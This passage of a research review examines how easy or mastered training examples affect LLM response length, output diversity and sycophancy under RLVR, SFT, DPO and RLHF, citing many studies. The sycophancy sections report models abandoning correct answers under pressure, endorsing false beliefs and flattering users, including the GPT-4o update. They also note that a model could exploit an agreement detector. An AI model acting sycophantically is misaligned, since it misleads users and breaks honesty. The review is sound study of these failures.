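*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compares easy and hard problems more directly. The researchers sampled eight answers to each MATH training problem and called a problem easy if all eight were correct, hard if none were, and medium otherwise. They then trained separate models on each group with GRPO. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 30.9 percent to 33.6 percent with the easy problems and to 31.9 percent with the hard ones. Training on the full dataset raised it to 37.6 percent.

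The paper states that easy problems led to shorter responses and hard ones to longer ones, but it gives no average lengths for the three groups. Its main evidence is changes inside the models. To find these, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. They kept this network fixed and used it to track how strongly each feature was tied to reasoning words as the models trained.

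They also trained models on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each group. Easy problems strengthened a feature that responds to the equals sign before a calculation's result, and another that responds to "There" in statements such as "There are 9 such numbers." Medium and hard problems weakened both features. Medium problems strengthened features for working steps, such as "substituting" and "Simplifying". Hard problems strengthened features that respond to "Therefore", "so" and "is", which the paper describes as verbose filler. Easy problems weakened those features.

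These results support the idea that easy problems teach models to answer directly and deliberate less. However, the researchers inferred what each feature does from the words it responds to, and "Therefore" can introduce a real deduction as easily as padding. Other features fit this idea less well. Only one clearly interpretable feature was unique to the model trained on the full easy group, and it promoted words such as "Lemma" and "formal", which suggest a more elaborate write-up. Features that emerged only with hard problems included some for words such as "implies" and "conclude".

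The easy and medium problems in the single-problem runs were also closer in difficulty than their labels suggest. The easy ones started with average rewards between 0.70 and 0.88, and the medium ones between 0.59 and 0.81. Some of the easy ones probably passed the test of eight correct answers partly by luck. None of the ten easy problems was saturated at the start, but the model later reached a reward of 0.99 on all of them.

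One hard problem, a geometry question, had the opposite effect from the others and made answers shorter. The model sometimes wrote only the final answer, 40, and GRPO reinforced this response because it was correct. Within 58 steps, the model's average response fell from 511 to 46 tokens, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0 to 48.4 percent. A hard problem can therefore shorten answers drastically if the rare response that is rewarded is short. This brevity is harmful because the model stops reasoning through problems that require it.

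An appendix describes training on 190 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had either always or never solved in 512 attempts each, leaving no room for a reward signal. The advantages vanished and the KL penalty dominated the updates. This supports the idea that complete mastery removes GRPO's usual pressure on length, but the set mixed mastered problems with ones the model never solved, and the researchers tracked accuracy and distance from the reference model, not length.

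The KL penalty may also affect length. When Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on four problems that their model never solved, some of its outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They suggest that shorter responses incurred a smaller penalty. The same could in principle happen on problems that a model always solves, since the reward provides no training signal in either case.

### Rewarding brevity on mastered problems

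Problems without a useful reward signal are common. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, sampled eight answers to each problem in two popular training sets. Only 46.9 percent of the problems in one set and 27.1 percent in the other produced both right and wrong answers. To make use of the overly easy problems, they added a relative length reward, which scores shorter answers higher than longer ones to the same problem. They report that the model reasoned more efficiently with no loss of overall performance.

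When every answer to a problem is correct, even a small bonus for brevity strongly affects training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Training on that problem then only teaches the model to be brief. If the grader gave the same bonus to longer answers instead, training would favor length just as strongly.

### What decides the direction

An easy example makes a model's answers longer if training tends to favor the longer responses to it, and shorter if it tends to favor the shorter ones. How easy the example is affects how much it still influences the model, and sometimes which responses training favors, but ease alone doesn't consistently make answers longer or shorter.

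When RLVR rewards only correctness, training on an easy problem should shorten answers if the model's occasional failures are its longest attempts. A tight token limit makes this more likely because it causes long attempts to fail. As the model stops failing, this effect fades, and any further change in length has to come from another part of the training objective, such as a length bonus, an entropy bonus or the KL penalty. The entropy bonus in Wang, Yang and colleagues' run may explain why answers to the sail problem grew so long late in training.

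Preference training has no comparable check on length. If people compare two correct answers to the rice question and prefer the one that shows its working, DPO keeps pushing the model toward the longer answer even after it has learned to favour it, though more and more weakly. RLHF can keep pushing as long as the reward model scores longer answers higher. Easy examples are therefore most likely to lengthen answers when the responses are equally correct and the labels or the reward model consistently favour the longer one. But if the hard pairs favour longer answers just as consistently, removing only the easy pairs will still leave the model writing long answers.

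## Does training past mastery narrow the range of answers?

A model can also lose variety and answer the same prompt in nearly the same way every time. Researchers call this mode collapse, in which the model concentrates its probability on a few kinds of response. There is some evidence that repeated SFT on mastered examples causes it. In preference training and reinforcement learning, it is harder to tell whether repetition is the cause, because the training objectives themselves can favour a narrow range of answers.

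### Training until the loss is almost zero

In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) continued SFT far past the usual stopping point. They trained base models with 1.1 billion to 70 billion parameters for 20 epochs each on the same 2,000 passages of fiction, until the training loss was close to zero.

The models became much more confident in their next-token predictions, even on new text. On 300 passages from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News, the average probability Llama 3.1 8B gave its top token rose from 48 percent before this training to 74 percent afterwards. Much of the added confidence was misplaced, since the model's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss, rose from 13 to 103.

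Yet people rated the model's writing more highly after the training. When they compared its continuation of each passage with the original author's, they judged the model's at least as good 43 percent of the time, up from 26 percent before the training. Both figures are for greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. With ordinary sampling, the model scored 38.5 percent before the training, still below the overtrained model's 43 percent.

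Much of the improvement probably comes from less repetition, because base models tend to repeat themselves under greedy decoding. At the end of Llama's longer continuations, 35 percent of tokens were distinct before the training and 63 percent were afterwards, compared with 74 percent in the human authors' text. Continuations of different passages did not become more alike on average, and the most similar ones became less alike.

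These measures don't show that the model gained variety in its answers to any one prompt. Greedy decoding gives a single answer per prompt, so the study compared words within a text and compared texts on different subjects. Because the model's predictions are sharper, repeated sampling from the same prompt would probably produce more similar answers. Carlsson and colleagues warn that ordinary sampling from these models may be almost deterministic.

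Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, so sharper probabilities alone could not have improved the text. Training must also have changed how the model ranks tokens. Carlsson and colleagues hypothesize that reaching a very low loss teaches a model to rank suitable tokens at the top. They don't know why this carries over to new text, and the training passages only partly determine the result. Training on the same passages in a different order changed about 30 percent of the model's top predictions, and a model trained on news continued fiction better than one trained on fiction.

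### One attempt against many

A more confident model may give a better first answer but benefit less from further attempts. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 MATH problems to give answers directly, without working. They then sampled many answers to each of 500 test problems and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right:

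| Epochs of training | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

An example with two problems shows how both trends can occur together. Suppose one model always gives the same answer to each problem, and is right on the first and wrong on the second. It solves half of the problems however many attempts it makes. A second model, whose answers vary, gives the right answer to each problem 10 percent of the time. On average, it solves 10 percent of the problems with one attempt at each, 52 percent with seven, and 81 percent with 16.

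Chen, Raventós and colleagues also looked at which training problems contributed to the decline. At two points in the first epoch, they calculated how a small update on unseen problems of each difficulty level would affect the model's chance of solving test problems within 256 attempts. Early in the epoch, updates on problems at every level raised that chance. Near the end, updates on the second-easiest problems no longer raised it, and updates on the easiest problems lowered it.

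This is unusually direct evidence that easy examples can narrow a model's answers, but the difficulty levels came from the dataset, not the model's own success rate. The model still solved only about 4 percent of test problems on its first attempt, so it may not have mastered many of the easiest problems. The calculation also predicts the effect of only one small update, and the researchers did not train separate models on easy and hard problems.

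Their remedy reduces an example's gradient as the model becomes more likely to give the right answer. When the aim is at least one right answer in 256 attempts, an example keeps 88 percent of its gradient when the model's probability of giving the right answer is 0.1 percent, 21 percent when it is 1 percent, and almost none when it is 5 percent. Training on a problem therefore nearly stops long before the model masters it in the usual sense.

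Chen, Raventós and colleagues tested a version of this remedy on models that learned from worked solutions, using a loss meant to improve success within 64 attempts. After five epochs, models trained with this loss solved 64.3 percent of problems within 64 attempts, compared with 60.9 percent for ordinary SFT. On a single attempt they solved fewer, 7.8 percent compared with 9.9 percent. Ordinary SFT also did much less damage than in the first experiment, since its accuracy with 64 attempts barely changed between the third and fifth epochs. The severe narrowing in the first experiment may therefore depend on training the model to answer without writing out its working.

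### New examples and repeated ones

SFT does not always make a model less varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt match. If a model gives one answer 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent, two answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the split is 90 and 10 percent, the probability is 0.82.

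Researchers fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on people's responses to three large surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. With enough data, all four came close to the human rate on every survey. The researchers also measured how similar solutions to programming problems were. Some models' solutions were initially more varied than people's and others' were less varied, but fine-tuning moved both groups toward the human level.

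Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's matching probability can't differ from the target's by more than the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions. If the divergence is 0.01, the difference is at most 0.1. A model that fits varied data closely must therefore be varied too. But this result is of little use for judging overtraining, because they changed the number of distinct examples, and in the survey experiments they stopped training early. A model that makes many passes over one answer per question can memorize those answers and drift from the distribution they came from.

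In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) come closer to testing continued training after mastery. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to choose the answers on one side, and tested them on held-out questions throughout training.

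With SFT, the models learned to choose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions within a small fraction of the first epoch. As training continued, they became less able to take the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to. By the end, Llama-3.1 almost never followed both instructions correctly. Outright refusal explained only a small share of the failures, because the models usually could no longer identify which answer matched the view in the prompt.

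The lost ability was easy to restore. After a small number of updates on questions about which answer matched which view, Llama-3.1's rates of recognizing the views and following either instruction rose from near zero to more than 90 percent, though the model mostly kept its trained default. Some of that recovery may be transfer between similar tasks, because the recognition questions resembled the test prompts. The original training was also deliberately one-sided, so the damage could be smaller on a dataset that includes requests for both views.

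### A slight preference among good answers

In RLHF, a model can lose variety even if it never trains past mastery. If training maximizes reward with a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose the reference model answers the rice question in prose 60 percent of the time and with bulleted steps 40 percent of the time. Both versions are correct, but the reward model scores the prose 0.1 higher. With β at 0.05, that difference multiplies the odds of prose over bullets by e², or about 7.39. The prose share becomes 0.6 × 7.39 / (0.6 × 7.39 + 0.4), or about 92 percent, and the bulleted share falls to about 8 percent.

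The result depends heavily on β, and it can also reverse the reference model's preference:

| β | Prose, if it scores 0.1 higher | Bullets, if they score 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 83% |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | 99% |

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) apply the same formula to disagreement between people. If 80 percent of raters prefer one answer and 20 percent the other, and the reference model gives both equal probability, the best policy at β = 0.1 gives the majority's choice 99.9999 percent of the time. They suggest that training can likewise remove the choice between two synonyms. The size of the effect depends on how evenly raters are divided. A 51 to 49 split becomes 60 to 40 at β = 0.1 and 98 to 2 at β = 0.01, while an even split stays even.

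Slocum and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the KL penalty because its weight, β, controls both how closely the policy follows the reference model and how widely it spreads its answers. They propose a separate setting for each. With the spread setting at 1 and a neutral reference model, an 80 to 20 split among raters gives an 80 to 20 split in the answers. Removing the penalty would make the narrowing worse, since the best policy would then always give a highest-scoring answer.

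### Competing explanations

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the objective as a whole causes the loss of variety. The best policy under it often produces a narrow range of answers, so even perfect optimization with unlimited computing power would not preserve variety. They adjust the rewards of all sufficiently good answers so that the best policy gives them equal probability. In the rice example with β at 0.05, this would raise the bulleted answer's reward to 0.02 above the prose answer's, exactly offsetting the reference model's preference for prose.

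If every correct answer instead gets a reward of 1, the best policy keeps the reference model's ratio between the probabilities of any two of them, so an answer that was 15 times as likely as another stays 15 times as likely. In theory, RLVR with a KL penalty therefore removes wrong answers but neither narrows nor widens the range of correct ones.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often makes a model more accurate on a single attempt but less likely to get at least one correct answer in many attempts. The paper attributes this partly to the usual reverse KL penalty and recommends other ways of measuring distance from the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the form of the penalty matters less than its strength and the sizes of the rewards and reference probabilities. In their analysis, forward KL can also lead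 to a narrow optimum.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another explanation for why answers narrow under right-or-wrong rewards. The ideal policy would be the base model with its wrong answers removed, but a real network may be unable to represent that exactly. Suppose the best varied policy it can represent is right 99 percent of the time and has a KL divergence of 1 from the reference model, while a policy that always gives the same correct answer has a divergence of 3. Each policy's score is its accuracy minus β times its divergence. With β at 0.01, the varied policy scores higher, at 0.98 to 0.97. With β at 0.001, the single-answer policy scores higher, at 0.997 to 0.989. A weak penalty can therefore favor a policy that loses nearly all variety to gain the last percentage point of accuracy. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

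The path training takes can also narrow the range of answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the goal of maximizing average reward, which creates a pressure that a KL penalty opposes but doesn't remove. Its remedy divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so good answers earn more reward when they are rare. Without a KL penalty, the resulting policy gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward, so two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9 would get about 53 and 47 percent.

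Training can narrow a model's range of answers even when all correct answers get the same reward. Suppose a simple policy has a separate logit for each answer, and gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 and a wrong one 0.1. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and the wrong one gets 0, the average reward is 0.9. Each answer's logit changes on average in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and that average. This gives the more common correct answer a push of 0.06 and the rarer one only 0.03, so the common one pulls ahead. Once the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 0.01, these pushes are only about a tenth as large, so most of the narrowing in this example happens on the way to mastery.

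Human raters may also narrow the range of answers by preferring familiar wording. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find a response more helpful when a base model assigned its wording a higher probability. The estimated strength of this typicality bias was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. The paper argues that, when several responses are equally good, the optimal policy raises each one's reference probability to a power greater than 1 that increases with the bias, then rescales, which favours the responses that were already most likely.

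With α at 0.57 and β at 0.05, that power is 12.4, which would turn a 60 to 40 split into more than 99 to 1. But this probably overstates the effect, because the researchers estimated α from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. With that difference accounted for, the power for a 200-token response is only about 1.06, which barely changes the split. For a ten-token joke, it is about 2.1, which makes the split roughly 70 to 30. The bias could still matter for long responses if β is much smaller.

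A different prompt can recover some of the missing variety. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for several responses together with their probabilities, diversity in creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with an ordinary request, and the method recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this technique did no better overall than asking for all the answers in a list. So a narrow range of answers to a single request doesn't prove that the model can no longer produce others.

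### Which stage of training narrows the answers

To find where variety disappears, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from every stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes below are in percentage points of the base model's diversity:

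| Training path | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning model) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (general assistant) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues attribute most of the Think model's loss of diversity to SFT and say DPO played a larger role in Instruct. They think the training data explain much of the difference. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models, while Instruct's data came from more sources. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after Think's own SFT, which had left 38 percent of the base model's diversity. Instruct's SFT raised this to 62 percent, so further fine-tuning on broader data can restore some variety.

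The model lost more diversity on easier tasks. After SFT, the Think model kept 36 percent of the base model's diversity on grade-school problems, where its accuracy was 92 percent, and 54 percent on geometry problems, where its accuracy was 50 percent. This is consistent with the worry that training on easy examples narrows a model's answers. However, the researchers compared test tasks, not training examples, and grade-school problems may allow fewer distinct solutions.

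Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 57 to 64 percent of the drop in diversity remained on mathematics, 83 percent on instruction following, and less than 10 percent on one of the programming tests. The remaining answers also varied more in wording than in meaning. In the Think model's stories, measured variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so counting different words could miss the collapse.

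### Repetition or the objective

These stage comparisons can't separate the effect of repeated training on mastered examples from the effects of other changes in a stage. The best evidence that repetition matters comes from SFT, because Chen, Raventós et al. and Dierking et al. both followed models through longer training on the same data. In the runs by Dierking et al., the models had also learned the intended default well before they lost most of their ability to take the other side.

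With a fixed reward and KL penalty, the optimal policy is also fixed, and extra training can only bring the model closer to it. In the rice example, the optimum is 92 percent prose at β = 0.05. Repetition might explain why the model reaches that share, but more repetition would not raise it to 99 percent unless the rewards changed.

In DPO, the margin can keep growing, but most of the narrowing between the two responses happens before the pair counts as easy. A margin of 0.1 at β = 0.05 already gives the 92 to 8 split. By a margin of 1, training has multiplied the odds in favour of the chosen response by about 485 million. Stopping at a margin of 4 would therefore be much too late to preserve a balance between the two, but it could still prevent the squeezing effect, or a shift that all responses share, from damaging other answers.

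In RLVR, too, most of the narrowing may happen before a problem becomes easy. Reinforcement learning reduced the diversity of Instruct's answers to grade-school problems by a further 37 percent of the base model's diversity. But the measurements were taken before and after the whole stage, so they don't show whether the diversity fell while the model was still making mistakes or after it had stopped.

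## Do easy examples make a model more sycophantic?

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when its data contain no examples of sycophancy. Whether easy examples contribute is still unclear, because the main studies did not record how well the model already handled each example. These studies do show that whether a model becomes more or less sycophantic depends mostly on how the rewarded responses differ from the others.

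Researchers have suspected for several years that preference training contributes to sycophancy. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

### When reward training raises agreement

If a user writes, "My rice recipe for four takes 300 grams, so I need 400 for six, right?", a sycophantic answer confirms the 400 grams, and a good one corrects it to 450. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define a policy's sycophancy as how often it endorses a false belief the user has expressed. They prove that RLHF raises this rate when agreement tends to go with a higher reward among the base policy's own answers.

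Let *p* be the share of the base policy's answers that agree with the user. Let M₁ be the average of exp(reward/β) over those answers, where β is the strength of the KL penalty (the paper uses β for the inverse). Let M₀ be the same average over the answers that correct the user, and Z the average over all answers. At the KL-penalized optimum, the share of agreeing answers changes by p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀)/Z. When the penalty is strong and training changes the policy only a little, whether this share rises or falls depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward.

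If every agreeing answer scores 0.1 higher than every correction, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.1/β). The effect depends heavily on how often the policy agreed to begin with:

| Agreement before training | After training, β = 0.05 | After training, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% |
| 20% | 65% | 97% |
| 1% | 7% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 13% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly disappears when the base policy is confident in its answer regardless of what the user believes, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. But the last column shows that a weak penalty can still make rare lapses common.

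When the penalty is weak (small β), training can make a kind of answer less common even if its average reward is higher. Suppose half of the base policy's answers agree with the user and score 1, while the other half correct the user, with 95 percent of corrections scoring 0 and 5 percent scoring 5. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.25. At β = 10, its share rises slightly, from 50 to 52 percent. At β = 1, the corrections that score 5 become much more common, and agreement falls to 25 percent.

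### Do rewards favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that sided with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Larger reward models did no better than smaller ones.

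They then sampled several answers to each prompt from a separate fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more samples made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after PPO training than before it. The direction of the change therefore matched the theory's prediction. However, the researchers had used different instructions to produce the two kinds of response, so part of the measured reward gap may reflect differences in length or tone.

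The reward model can learn to favor agreement from its labels, but this depends on how strong people's preferences are, not just on whether they choose agreement more than half the time. Suppose people choose an agreeing answer over nine out of ten corrections 60 percent of the time, but over the tenth only 1 percent of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54 percent of all comparisons, yet the corrections get a higher average reward, by about 0.09.

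Actual preference labels seem to favour agreement only weakly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade responses in three collections of human preferences. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, with the rest tied. In Community Alignment, which collects judgements from five countries, the difference was 1.5 percentage points. Counting only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim, shrank the three differences to between 0.1 and 2.3 points.

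Responses that agreed with the user often won because the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that such data could still teach a model to associate agreement with reward more broadly. This is one way easy examples could contribute to sycophancy, since a conversation is easy when the user is right and the model knows it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training a model on the data.

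Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. In the rice example, a penalty of 0.1 would exactly cancel the advantage of agreement. They prove that, among policies no more sycophantic than the base policy, the right penalty gives the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF result. The method only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a base policy that agreed 20 percent of the time would still do so afterwards. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training. The paper does not test the correction, although it cites earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy when a model chose among sampled answers.

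### If every sampled answer is already competent

Shapira and colleagues did not study prompts that the policy had mastered, so applying their theorem to easy examples is an inference. If the policy corrects the user's mistake every time, there are no answers that agree with the mistake to reinforce, and sycophancy in their sense cannot increase on that prompt. But a policy that always answers the plain rice question correctly may still give in when the user insists on 400 grams.

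The theorem covers any scorable feature of a response, including praise. Suppose half of the policy's answers praise the user's method, and the reward model adds 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for praise. On a mastered prompt, every answer is correct, so those with praise score 0.1 higher and training makes praise more common.

On a harder prompt, answers with praise may be wrong more often, because an answer that compliments a flawed method is more likely to follow it. If answers with praise are right 40 percent of the time and the others 60 percent, those with praise score 0.1 lower on average, and training under a strong KL penalty makes praise rarer. So an easy prompt can remove a check on flattery, but only if flattery and mistakes go together on hard prompts. If they are unrelated, praise has the same 0.1 advantage on both kinds of prompt, and GRPO would exaggerate that advantage on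 the mastered prompt, as it does any small difference in reward among correct answers.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. One of several changes in the update was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

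None of OpenAI's tests before release measured sycophancy. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

The incident shows that a change in rewards can make a widely used model noticeably sycophantic, but it is not evidence about easy examples. OpenAI did not report how well the model already handled the training prompts, and it changed several things at once. The new ratings may have mattered most where the main reward did not distinguish between answers, but they could just as easily have outweighed that reward on hard prompts.

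### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

DPO can also make a model more sycophantic even when its preference pairs do not favour agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested 49 models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model had initially answered correctly. After each answer, the user objected with one of 11 messages, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." Any change of answer was therefore a mistake.

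Olmo 3 7B abandoned its correct answer 12.5 percent of the time after SFT, 31.6 percent after DPO, and 33.0 percent after the final reinforcement learning stage. The model could answer all of these questions, so the increase came from how it responded to pressure, not from lost knowledge.

The DPO data offered no obvious explanation. Only 4 percent of the 260,000 pairs contained more than one turn of conversation. The user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs, and in those the chosen and rejected responses both complied, differing only in quality. A language model judge classified 5.9 percent of the chosen responses and 6.4 percent of the rejected ones as agreeing with a stance the user had taken. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one just 10.6 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for true premises. Training on these labels therefore taught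 the model to agree or disagree with users based on whether they were right.

In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. On the test of giving in to objections, the larger model changed its answer 13.6 percent of the time and the smaller one 0.6 percent. DPO on these pairs alone raised Olmo's rate to 38.1 percent (the paper's main text gives 35 percent).

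Blank and colleagues then reversed the labels, so that the smaller teacher's responses became the chosen ones. The prompts and responses stayed the same, but Olmo's rate fell to 0.6 percent. The direction of the change therefore depends on the traits that separate the two teachers, not the prompts. But the model's accuracy on the full set of questions also fell, from 58 to 39 percent, largely because it often rambled past the test's token limit before naming an answer.

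The researchers did not measure how easy the original pairs were, but many were probably easy for Olmo to rank, because one teacher was about 50 times as large as the other. Reversing the labels would also have turned pairs that Olmo ranked correctly into pairs it ranked wrongly, so the experiment did not hold difficulty constant.

The trained model also gave in far more often than the teacher it was meant to imitate, which suggests that DPO amplified the difference between the two teachers. SFT on the chosen responses from the full dataset raised the rate to only 21.3 percent, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that contrast good and bad responses raised it to between 32 and 45 percent.

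One of those methods was IPO. It may not be the IPO loss with a fixed target margin, because the paper cites a different method with the same initials. If it is that loss, its rate of 42.4 percent would count against the idea that models become sycophantic when training keeps widening the margin on pairs they already rank correctly. The rate is also less reliable because 27 percent of that model's second answers were unreadable.

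### The teachers' traits or their size

Blank and colleagues tested whether the difference between teachers predicts the result by training 15 more models with pairs of teachers from three families. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of giving in explained 76 percent of the variation in the students' rates.

The teachers' sizes predict the results about equally well, however. Across the 16 pairings for which the paper lists results, including the original one, the logarithm of the ratio of their parameter counts explains about 82 percent of the variation. More sycophantic teachers were usually also larger, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. In two families, the larger teacher was the less sycophantic of a pair, and these cases point in opposite directions:

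| Chosen teacher | Rejected teacher | Chosen teacher's rate | Rejected teacher's rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 32B | Olmo 2 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Olmo 2 7B | Olmo 2 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 6.6% |

With the Olmo 2 teachers, the student became more sycophantic when the more sycophantic teacher wrote the chosen responses. With the Qwen3 teachers, it became more sycophantic when the larger teacher wrote them, even though that teacher was slightly less sycophantic than the smaller one. DPO therefore seems to transfer something besides the measured trait, perhaps a general tendency to revise an answer when asked.

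Easy pairs may still play a role, because a larger size gap between the two teachers should also make their responses easier to tell apart. Ease might then affect how strongly DPO transfers the difference, while the labels determine its direction. Separating the effect of ease from that of the size gap would require pairs that differ in difficulty but come from the same two teachers.

Blank and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy by removing pairs in which the difference between the two responses, as represented inside the model, resembled the change that DPO had caused. Removing as many as 60,000 pairs did not reduce it, although in earlier work the same method had removed 63 percent of a different unwanted behaviour by filtering out 30,000 pairs. A second method was meant to find the 25,000 pairs that would do most to make a model yield to social pressure. Training on these raised sycophancy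 by less than 3 percentage points more than training on a random 25,000, and with Olmo's standard settings there was no difference.

The researchers conclude that the signal is spread thinly through the whole dataset. Neither method selected pairs by difficulty, so easy pairs could still carry more of the signal than hard ones. But if every pair carries a little of it, removing the easy ones would reduce sycophancy only by shrinking the dataset.

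### Why two studies disagree about the same model

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tracked sycophancy in Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B through training, using three measures. SycEval tests whether a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question when the user disputes it. A second benchmark, by Ethan Perez and colleagues, counts how often the model agrees with an opinion the user has stated. ELEPHANT measures emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing in replies to requests for personal advice.

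In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, the model's sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four combinations, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Yang, Zehr and colleagues conclude that most sycophancy arises during pretraining and SFT.

Both papers tested the same released versions of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, so their results should be compatible. The main difference is in how the user objects. The 11 objections in Blank and colleagues' main test never name another answer, whereas every objection in SycEval insists on a particular wrong one. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that name a wrong answer:

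| Model | Test | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Blank, no answer named | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Blank, wrong answer named | 97.5% | 96.7% | 94.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | SycEval, wrong answer named | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Blank, no answer named | 11.4% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Blank, wrong answer named | 71.4% | 61.2% | 65.7% |
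| Tülu 3 8B | SycEval, wrong answer named | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

When the user names a wrong answer, neither study finds a large effect of DPO on Olmo. In Blank and colleagues' version, the model gave in almost every time even before DPO, so DPO could hardly raise the rate. SycEval's rates were lower, perhaps because it let models explain their answers, while Blank and colleagues required a single letter. DPO's large effect on Olmo appears only when the user expresses doubt without suggesting another answer.

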